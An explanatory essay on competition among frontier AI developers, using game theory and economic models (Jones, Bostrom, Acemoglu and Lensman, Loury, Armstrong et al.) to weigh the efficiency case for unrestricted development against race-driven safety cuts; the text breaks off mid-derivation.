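# Does efficiency justify unrestricted AI development? Competition between AI companies and what restrains it

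## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some people argue that competition between these companies delivers better and cheaper AI sooner, so governments should leave development unrestricted, with no binding rules beyond general law on what companies train, how fast they train it, or what safeguards they use. Others argue that competition creates a race dynamic, in which each developer goes faster or takes less care because it expects its rivals to do so.

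In late 2026 the main competitors are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta; SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI; and Chinese companies such as Moonshot, whose models anyone can download and modify. They compete for customers, capital, computing power, staff and the technical lead. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), though Anthropic's figure includes its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI's includes only its own share of some such sales. On 19 November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by listing its shares and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, compared with about $1.95 trillion for SpaceX, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest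 Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Much of this capital goes to computing power. Anthropic has commitments of nearly $900 billion with suppliers, including Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google is also an investor in Anthropic, even though the two compete.

### Three claims that people run together

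Arguments about competition between AI companies usually contain three claims: that competition makes the companies less careful, that it produces a great deal of value, and that these benefits justify leaving development unrestricted. The first two are factual claims, which evidence can support or undermine. The third is a value judgement, so facts about benefits are not enough to establish it.

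The evidence for benefits is strong, at least on price. The investment research firm Morningstar calculated that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* connects this drop to models becoming more alike. The wider economic case for speed depends on much more than price.

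The claim about care is harder to check because nobody can observe the same company without its rivals, but outsiders can see the trade-off between safety and other spending. Wang and Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, that Anthropic told investors it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The company had earlier put safety work at about 6 percent of its research computing in a sample week in July. That figure doesn't show that competition lowered the share, but it does show that safety and capability draw on one budget, so a company under pressure from rivals could move money from one to the other.

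Competition may make AI much cheaper and also less safe. Whether that trade is a good one depends on who bears the danger. The danger to outsiders matters most here, and it is an example of what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. A driver with bad brakes may pay for a repair to protect himself, but he also endangers pedestrians, who had no say in what he spent.

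Suppose that a new model is worth 100 units to its developer and customers together, and exposes people who never bought it to an expected harm of 150. The developer and customers go ahead because they bear none of the harm, and the world ends up 50 worse off. If the outside harm is only 20, the same release leaves the world 80 better off. The benefit is 100 in both cases, so we can't judge a release by its benefit alone. Even when the harm is 20, a restriction might help. A safeguard that reduced the benefit by 10 and cut the harm to 5 would raise the total by 5, but the developer and customers wouldn't gain from adopting it.

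So a defender of unrestricted development must also make a claim about outsiders, such as that the harm to them is small, that courts already make companies pay for it, or that every available restriction would do more harm than it prevents. These claims are all defensible, but falling prices are not evidence for any of them. Likewise, proof that competition makes companies less careful would not by itself justify a law, because the lost care might have been worth little and because AI also benefits people who never paid for it. Those benefits are externalities too, and they count in favour of faster development.

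Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document a company gives to investors before it sells them shares, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't measure how large the outside harm might be. Still, Wang and Soni found few if any precedents for a company telling investors that its product might contribute to human extinction. Anthropic at least admitted that the people at risk include many who are not its customers.

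In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave three reasons why prices and lawsuits might not account for harms like these. The damage may be too diffuse to trace to one company, it may exceed what any company or insurer could pay, or it may fall on future generations, who cannot sue. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra and falls on others.

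They also compared a race on safety with a price war. In both, each company responds to pressure from its rivals, and all of them end up worse off than if they had held back together. But a price war mostly benefits the public, which is why antitrust law protects that kind of competition, while a race to cut safety can hurt both the companies and the public. Because the same rivalry can lower prices and safety margins at the same time, a general judgment for or against competition is of little use.

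### What a lead is worth

How hard companies race depends on what they expect to win. A first-mover advantage is whatever a company gains by arriving before its rivals. The company may tie customers to its product, so that switching becomes expensive, or secure scarce chips and researchers before its rivals can. When Anthropic filed to go public ahead of OpenAI in June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described this advantage as money and the chips, data centres and talent it can pay for.

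Coming second has advantages too. A late entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues conceded that if leads in AI are worth little, companies have less reason to trade safety for speed. Current evidence on the value of a lead is mixed. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and the research institute Epoch AI puts downloadable models only about four months behind, according to TechCentral.ie. That suggests any single lead is worth little. But more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, so a company that skips a release soon has little new to sell. Askell and colleagues called this kind of contest a perpetual race, in which there is no finishing line and companies hurry just to keep their position.

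### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps distinguish two situations that look alike to an outsider. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to be careful (test fully, release later) or fast, without seeing the other's decision. The payoffs below are invented, and only their ranking matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

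**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which means that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, even if all of them would gain by changing together.

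A penalty for going fast can make both companies careful. A penalty of 2 lowers the 4 to 2 and the 1 to −1, so each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Any penalty above 1 is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but it has to exceed 2 if they catch only half. It also has to be a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer, because a penalty on A alone makes A careful and leaves B fast, so that A gets 0 and B gets 4. Promises alone don't help, because each company still gets 4 instead of 3 by breaking its word if the other keeps its own. Inspection alone doesn't help either, because even if A learns that B is being careful, A still does better by going fast.

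**Assurance game**

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the two highest payoffs have changed places. Each company now does best if both are careful, perhaps because its managers believe a disaster caused by haste would ruin them along with everyone else. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. It is now a Nash equilibrium for both companies to be careful, but it is also one for both to be fast, since a company that expects its rival to rush will rush too.

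Everything turns on that expectation. Askell and colleagues wrote it as a condition. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will be careful. A should be careful when its average payoff from doing so is the higher one:

p × (both careful) + (1 − p) × (careful alone) > p × (fast alone) + (1 − p) × (both fast)

With the assurance game's payoffs, this becomes 4p > 3p + (1 − p), which holds once p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma it becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which never holds, so no amount of trust is enough. The assurance game, by contrast, may need only trust and some means of verification, because A wants to test properly once it can confirm that B is doing so. A needs more trust if it stands to lose more by being careful alone. If its payoff in that case is −2 instead of 0, p must be above three quarters.

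Real companies compete repeatedly, which makes cooperation more likely. A company that cheats one year can expect retaliation the next, and Askell and colleagues noted that this threat can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. The threat weakens if AI advances so quickly that a single lead decides the contest, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate. The tables leave out much else, including that care comes in degrees and that a company can fall short of it without meaning to.

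### Which game are AI companies playing?

Journalists tend to describe competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the label to the companies' position in 2026, when employees of several of them petitioned for a coordinated slowdown. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Separating the two seems a better starting point, because a company may want to beat its rivals to the next model and still be glad to match their testing.

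The payoffs themselves are disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the argument that racing to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is the best choice whatever the opponent does. It argues that racing increases the danger to the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, some developers who think they are trapped have misjudged their own interests, and better information would partly replace penalties as a way to discourage racing.

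A less discussed disagreement comes from the other side, where people think hurried development carries no serious danger. They are in effect describing a game called Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. A player earns 2.4 by being unsafe while the other is safe, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe, and 0.6 by being safe alone. Being unsafe is again the better choice whatever the other player does, but here both players also earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so there is no dilemma. In a Deadlock, a rule that slowed both companies would only make both poorer.

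Over the whole of that experimental game, two players who are always safe can each expect 59 points, and two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Both players therefore gain from mutual restraint only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent. That figure comes from an invented game and is not an estimate of the real risk, but it shows that the case for restraint depends on how likely a disaster is. When people disagree about whether AI companies need protection from their own competition, they often also disagree about that likelihood.

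The payoffs in these tables are the companies' own and leave out harm to outsiders, so two companies could settle on the best cell for themselves and still take more risk than the public would accept. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models a disaster that wipes out both firms, but even there the firms count only their own lost profits. The paper adds that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the losses to society. This externality is a separate problem from rivalry, because a monopolist with no competitors would still lack a reason to spend enough on protecting outsiders.

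### Who could restrain the race

Buyers are one possible restraint on AI companies. Customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one pay more for the safe one, so careful companies earn back what they spend on safety. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors "the market will reward" trustworthy systems, but also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Buyers can hardly inspect a model, though, when its own developers struggle to predict its failures. Self-interest also only gives buyers a reason to pay for their own safety, so to protect outsiders they would have to be willing to pay for other people's safety too.

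The companies could also restrain themselves, individually or jointly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty doesn't specify how much safety is enough, and it doesn't bind rivals. Anthropic warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". This is the situation in the top right-hand cell of both tables. Joint schemes have a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues contrasted the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which observers generally rate a success, with the chemical industry's weaker programme, and suggested that the nuclear scheme may work because a government regulator backs it with sanctions.

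Governments can impose such sanctions on every company in their territory, and can make developers pay for harm to outsiders. Askell and colleagues thought the combination of regulation, liability and the market was the most likely reason that drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. An AI regulator would have a harder job. It may know less than the companies about what their models can do, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect established firms. An American law would also bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not Moonshot in China, so American developers who fear Chinese competition would see it as the penalty that falls on A alone.

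## The efficiency argument for unrestricted development

According to the efficiency argument, competition produces more value sooner, so governments should leave AI development unrestricted. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put it bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". According to TechRadar's summary, his examples of what AI could bring include cleaner, cheaper energy from nuclear fusion and new cures, since he considers medicine to be in the "stone age". Four months earlier, he had called for much larger and faster AI development in another essay, according to Fortune (2023). His firm invests in AI companies, so he would profit from the policy he recommends, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

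### Lives, prices and knowledge

Even people who want to slow AI down accept that some people will die because of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he wants to improve models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He and Andreessen disagree about what the extra time would achieve.

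They may also disagree about how much people would lose from a slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using the current ones, whose uses in science and medicine they have barely explored. If so, people would lose only the benefits that better models would have added during the delay. Those could still be large, especially if some cures need abilities that no current model has.

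The efficiency argument also relies on consumers getting most of the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. He also estimated that innovators start with about 7 percent of the value and that their profits then shrink by about a fifth each year as others catch up. Andreessen cites the 2.2 percent estimate in the manifesto. It is evidence against the complaint that fast development mainly enriches a few companies, and the steep fall in AI prices is consistent with Nordhaus's estimate.

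But Nordhaus measured how people divide the benefits of innovation, without subtracting harms to outsiders. His result also depends on competitors reducing the innovator's profit, which they could still do if every company had to run the same safety tests. The result is therefore a good argument against monopoly, but a much weaker one against a rule that applies to every company.

Some defenders argue that competition makes companies serve the public even when they mean only to serve themselves. In July 2026, 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, signed a letter urging Washington not to overly restrict models that anyone can download, according to Tech Policy Press. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* describes signing it as a selfish act that also suited consumers, because each signatory benefits when models become cheaper and are not controlled by just two companies.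 The newsletter's author concedes that the argument depends on AI being a useful commodity like oil and not something that could subjugate humanity. The argument considers buyers' interests but largely leaves out the harm to everyone else if he is wrong.

The rest of the argument is about knowledge, and Andreessen borrows it from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that no central planner can gather what millions of people know about their own needs and costs, but that prices put this knowledge to use. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, based a rule on a similar idea in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society should deal with problems as they appear, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He thought that a government that plans around worst cases never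 finds out what the best cases would have been.

GPT-2, an early language model, is an example of a false alarm about AI. OpenAI withheld the full version in 2019 because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center noted in The Blaze (2026) that the model now looks primitive and that no catastrophe followed its release. Supporters of a slowdown also have knowledge problems. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing in the near future, but writes that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Leicht adds that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody designs a better one first.

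But Hayek's point doesn't apply to externalities, because prices leave them out even when everyone knows about them. The market therefore doesn't limit them, even though regulators may know too little to set a good limit themselves.

Other defenders doubt that anyone could slow AI. In the summer of 2026 a friend asked the economist Tyler Cowen what could stop or significantly slow it, and he answered, "Not much." He argued that even if a bubble burst and large AI companies went bankrupt, the technology's foundations would survive, as the internet did after the dot-com crash. In an interview for Metatrends' *The Future Cannot Be Paused*, Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, explained why he thinks AI cannot be paused. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, he called restricting knowledge "a very dangerous idea" and said that American secrecy had failed to keep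 the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union.

This claim is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's, because a law that cannot slow AI cannot cause deaths by delaying it. Someone who holds both claims could reply that a law would slow AI only in the country that passed it. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cowen's *A Doomsday Scenario for American AI* (2026) among versions of the argument that whoever slows down only lets a rival press ahead. But that is an objection only to unilateral restraint, and the world as a whole might still gain from a slower pace.

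### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) he supposed that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. When society stops, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

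The 1 percent is an assumption, but not an extreme one in the current debate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10 percent, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, which is about 1 percent a year if spread evenly. This is one researcher's guess, and GZERO Media itself is sceptical of extinction.

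Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk, c for consumption and u(c) for the wellbeing it gives. Society wants to maximise the chance of surviving multiplied by the wellbeing of the survivors:

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

Consumption today counts as 1. One more year of AI adds about g × c × u′(c) to wellbeing, where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption, and costs about δ × u(c) in lives. So society should continue as long as

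u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) < g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put it at about 6 for Americans today, based on how much money people accept for taking small risks of death. The right side is 10 ÷ 1 = 10. Since 6 is less than 10, society should start using AI.

It should stop when the left side reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

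When γ = 1, wellbeing and the left side of the rule are both 6 + ln c. The left side reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or when consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10 percent a year that takes 40 years, with a 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent, chance of extinction over that time. When γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and the left side is 7c − 1. The left side reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so people should stop once they are 57 percent richer. That takes about four and a half years and carries a 4.4 percent chance of extinction.

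| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when society stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2.4% |

The growth rate and the danger are the same in every row. One person could therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction and another only about one in forty, even if they agree on every fact about AI and differ only on how much very rich people gain from becoming richer. Economists commonly use all three values of γ.

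The curvature γ matters even more if AI brings unlimited wealth. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 6 today and can never rise above 7, so even infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With γ = 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certainty.

The rule also shows how much the argument depends on fast growth. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5, and society should never start, whatever the curvature. Cowen expects much less growth than Jones assumed. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he thinks human bottlenecks will let AI raise growth only from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5. If that is the whole gain, Jones's rule allows a yearly risk of at most about 0.08 percent, or one in 1,200. A year's delay would lower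 later incomes by only about half a percent. Cowen's case for speed therefore holds only if the danger is very small, which he may well believe.

He has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could bet on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that such people had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. This advice is consistent with their worries. An investor who expects AI companies either to prosper or to destroy the world should buy their shares, because a bet on destruction can never pay out. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to δ.

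### People who die while waiting

Jones's numbers change a good deal when AI saves lives as well as raising incomes. Extra consumption is worth less to someone who is already rich, but an extra year of life doesn't lose value in the same way. Suppose AI would double everyone's remaining years without changing their incomes. People who value every year equally would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death in exchange, because at that risk their expected remaining years would be the same as without AI.

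The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread concern about AI risk, carried this reasoning further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom compared developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will die without it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. On that comparison alone, building it lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

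That figure assumes that people must choose between building it now and never building it. They could also build it later, once it is safer, and Bostrom spent much of the paper on that choice. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what it depends on. About 0.75 percent of the people now alive die each year. Suppose that launching today would carry a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts this chance by a steady rate k each year. Because the years after a successful launch are so numerous, the years before it hardly matter, and the best plan is to wait until the danger has fallen to

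0.75 ÷ (0.75 + k), with k in percent per year

If k is 10, the right time to launch is when the danger has fallen to 7 percent, after about ten and a half years. If k is 50, people should wait until it falls to 1.5 percent, which takes only about five years. If k is 1, the threshold is 43 percent, so they should launch at once, because more people would die while waiting than the research would save. The case for delay depends on how much each year of waiting reduces the danger, which can't be determined from an estimate of today's danger.

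Delay can even increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model in use from the danger of training a stronger one. If all the danger came from use, at a constant rate, slower development would only add years of exposure.

Bostrom's conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions. He assumed that a successful superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives, which nobody has shown. He also counted only people who already exist, so his calculation includes the roughly 40 years of life each of them would lose to extinction but no loss for those who would have been born later. Someone who gives any substantial weight to later generations will tolerate far less risk, because a few years' delay would do those generations little harm, while extinction would prevent them from ever living.

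In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before deploying it in full, so he did not recommend unrestricted development either. Someone would have to be able to enforce that pause just when going ahead looked most profitable. Bostrom also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, which is close to Leicht's worry.

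### When it pays to learn first

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, studies how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is. In the paper's model, each sector can keep its old methods or switch to a new technology that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to cause serious damage, and a sector that has already switched might then be unable to switch back.

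Time gives people information. Let μ be the probability that the technology is dangerous, and suppose that, if it is, the danger would come to light at a rate λ per year. After t quiet years the probability has fallen to

μe^(−λt) ÷ (1 − μ + μe^(−λt))

If the probability that a technology is harmful (μ) starts at 20 percent, and a harmful technology causes a disaster at a rate (λ) of 10 percent a year, ten years without a disaster lower μ to about 8 percent. A sector that waits loses some output but keeps the option of never adopting a technology that proves harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore found that it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

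They also found that, contrary to the efficiency argument, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption, provided that the damage it might do grows in proportion to its power. Switching a year early gains a sector one year of extra output, but a harmful technology that it can't abandon damages it every year from then on. With interest at 5 percent, damage that grows by 2 percent a year adds up to 33 times its first-year amount in today's money, and damage that grows by 4 percent a year adds up to 100 times. Faster improvement can therefore increase the harm from a mistake by more than it increases the gain from adopting early.

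Companies that don't pay for all the damage their AI causes will adopt it too early. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but it is generally not enough, because the danger differs between uses. A government might want AI used for translation long before it wants AI running power stations.

This result is weaker if mistakes are easy to undo, or if people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, as Thierer's trial and error assumes. Slow adoption would then also slow learning, though people may learn as much from a small trial as from a large one. The result concerns the use of a technology across the economy, whereas the dispute over frontier AI is partly about whether to create the most capable models at all. It is relevant to that dispute if creating such a model is hard to reverse, for example because anyone can download it.

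Fist and Khan apply a similar logic to policy in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They accept that slowing AI could delay cures and reduce the wealth that robotic labour might bring. They recommend preparing now to slow automated AI research if it proves dangerous, and choosing measures that would have few downsides if it doesn't. They also think good preparation might let AI spread faster and more widely than it does today.

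### Races that are too fast without any danger

The economist Glenn Loury showed in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) that companies can race too fast even when the invention harms nobody. Imagine that two companies compete for a discovery worth V, and that the first to find it takes everything. Each pays a sum x at the start, which buys it a chance h per year of success. Its rival's chance is a, and the interest rate is r. The company expects to earn

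V × h ÷ (h + a + r) − x

Slightly raising the company's chance of making the discovery is worth V(a + r) ÷ (h + a + r)² to the company, but only Vr ÷ (h + a + r)² to the two companies together. The difference comes from cases in which the company wins a prize its rival would otherwise have won. The company counts that as a gain, but society would have had the discovery anyway.

Suppose a discovery is worth 100, interest is 5 percent, and a company must spend 1,200 × h² to have a chance h of making the discovery each year. In the race, each company spends 12 for a 10 percent chance per year. The discovery arrives after five years on average, and its net value is 56 after both companies' research costs. If they agreed on the spending that was best for both, each would spend about 5, the discovery would take almost eight years, and its net value would be 62. The race brings the discovery nearly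 three years sooner, but the extra research costs more than the time saved is worth. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz reached the related conclusion that competition can push the speed of research above the social optimum.

The example assumes that the winner keeps the full value of the discovery, but Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2 percent. A company that keeps little of the value it creates has too little reason to invest, and this can outweigh its wish to beat a rival. With the numbers above, the race is too fast only if the winner keeps more than about 44 percent of the value. If AI companies keep as little as Nordhaus's innovators did, and AI poses no danger, they are probably investing too little, and the usual remedy would be a subsidy.

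Nobody knows how much of the value they create AI companies will keep, and some of the revenue they compete for would otherwise go to a rival. So neither defenders of speed nor their critics can assume they know whether the pace competition produces is efficient or too fast.

### Who chooses the risk

Jones and Bostrom both asked how much risk is worth taking for humanity, or for everyone now alive. Neither showed that AI companies would choose that level of risk if governments left them alone. Someone can believe that faster AI is worth a 4 percent chance of catastrophe and still object to a company making that choice for everyone.

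A company faces different incentives from the society in Jones's model. Suppose it wants only to maximise the expected value of its shares, and would lose only those shares in a disaster. Each extra dollar of share value then counts as much as the last, so γ is zero and the left side of Jones's rule is always 1. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the company should continue as long as its value grows by more than 1 percent a year. It would continue long after the society with γ = 2 had stopped, even if everyone agreed about the danger. Gan notes that when companies compete, each also bears only part of the danger its own speed adds.

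Companies keep only a small share of the benefits, but this wouldn't matter if they bore the same share of the harms. A company that received 2 percent of each would weigh them in the right proportion and make the same choice society would. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so its share of the harm shrinks as the disaster grows.

Companies also have no special authority to decide how quickly the benefit of extra wealth diminishes, or how much people not yet born should count, though these judgements move the acceptable risk from about 2 percent to a third or more. People's interests also differ. On Bostrom's assumptions, an old or sick person gains most from rapid development, while a healthy child loses less by waiting. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" such power over the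 human future. 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

Defenders reply that restricting AI also means choosing for everyone. A law that delays a cure puts patients at risk of death without their consent, and patients who would have lived are harder to notice than victims of an accident. Czerniawski objects to letting "unelected experts" decide what Americans may build and wants companies to answer for "concrete failures" instead. After the security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, he called for better isolation of test systems, tighter access and closer monitoring, but not an industry-wide slowdown. "If Amodei wants to slow down, he can," he wrote, and anyone who wants more caution can try to persuade customers, investors and other developers.

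The point about delay is a good one, so supporters of a slowdown must also justify the risks they impose. But it doesn't favour companies over governments, because voters didn't elect the companies' managers either and can at least remove a government. Holding companies to account for concrete failures works well when failures are small and frequent enough to learn from, as with most software, but badly if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The freedom to slow down alone is also of little use to a company that expects its rivals to carry on.

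Thierer's own rule allows limits where someone can show a compelling case of serious harm. The dispute is then over what counts as compelling, and it concerns harms short of extinction as well. GZERO Media thinks AI is unlikely to end civilisation but still wants regulation, because criminals and hostile states already use it for cyberattacks and surveillance.

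## The first formal model of a race between AI developers (2013)

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far AI developers would cut their safety work to beat their rivals, depending on how many rivals there are, how capable they are and how much each minds losing. The model contains no data about real companies, so its percentages are not forecasts. Readers can use it to see how much danger each assumption produces, and can change the assumptions.

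### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4.

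The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the example, the careless winner's AI has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers never finish their AIs, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity even if its managers like their competitors.

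The remaining quantity, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully careful team, whatever their capabilities. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution gives a team an advantage equal to only a tenth of the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues first assumed that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This assumption puts all the teams in the same position, so Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium in which all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n.

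To find it, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. The cut changes the result only if the team's capability was less than ε below that of its strongest rival. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut gains the team ε × es/μ.
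3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams, s falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or four. But a team's cut can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and with five teams each expects to win only one race in five.

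Every team would do better under a common rule requiring full safety. Each would still win as often as before, because they would all slow down equally, and nobody would face a disaster. The average payoff would rise from 0.375 to 0.5 with two teams, and from 0.06 to 0.2 with five. But any team that broke the rule alone would gain, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When teams know more

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. In equilibrium it chooses

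s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

A strong team takes more care because it will probably win and so has more to lose from a dangerous AI. A weak team can take more risks because its carelessness will harm it only if it wins, which is unlikely. Despite taking more care, the most capable team always wins.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, this makes s equal to x/2. The strongest possible team chooses 0.75, exactly what every team chose when nobody knew anything, and all weaker teams choose less. The winner's capability is 1 on average, so its safety is 0.5 on average and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. As long as μ is no more than en − e + 1, the general formula is

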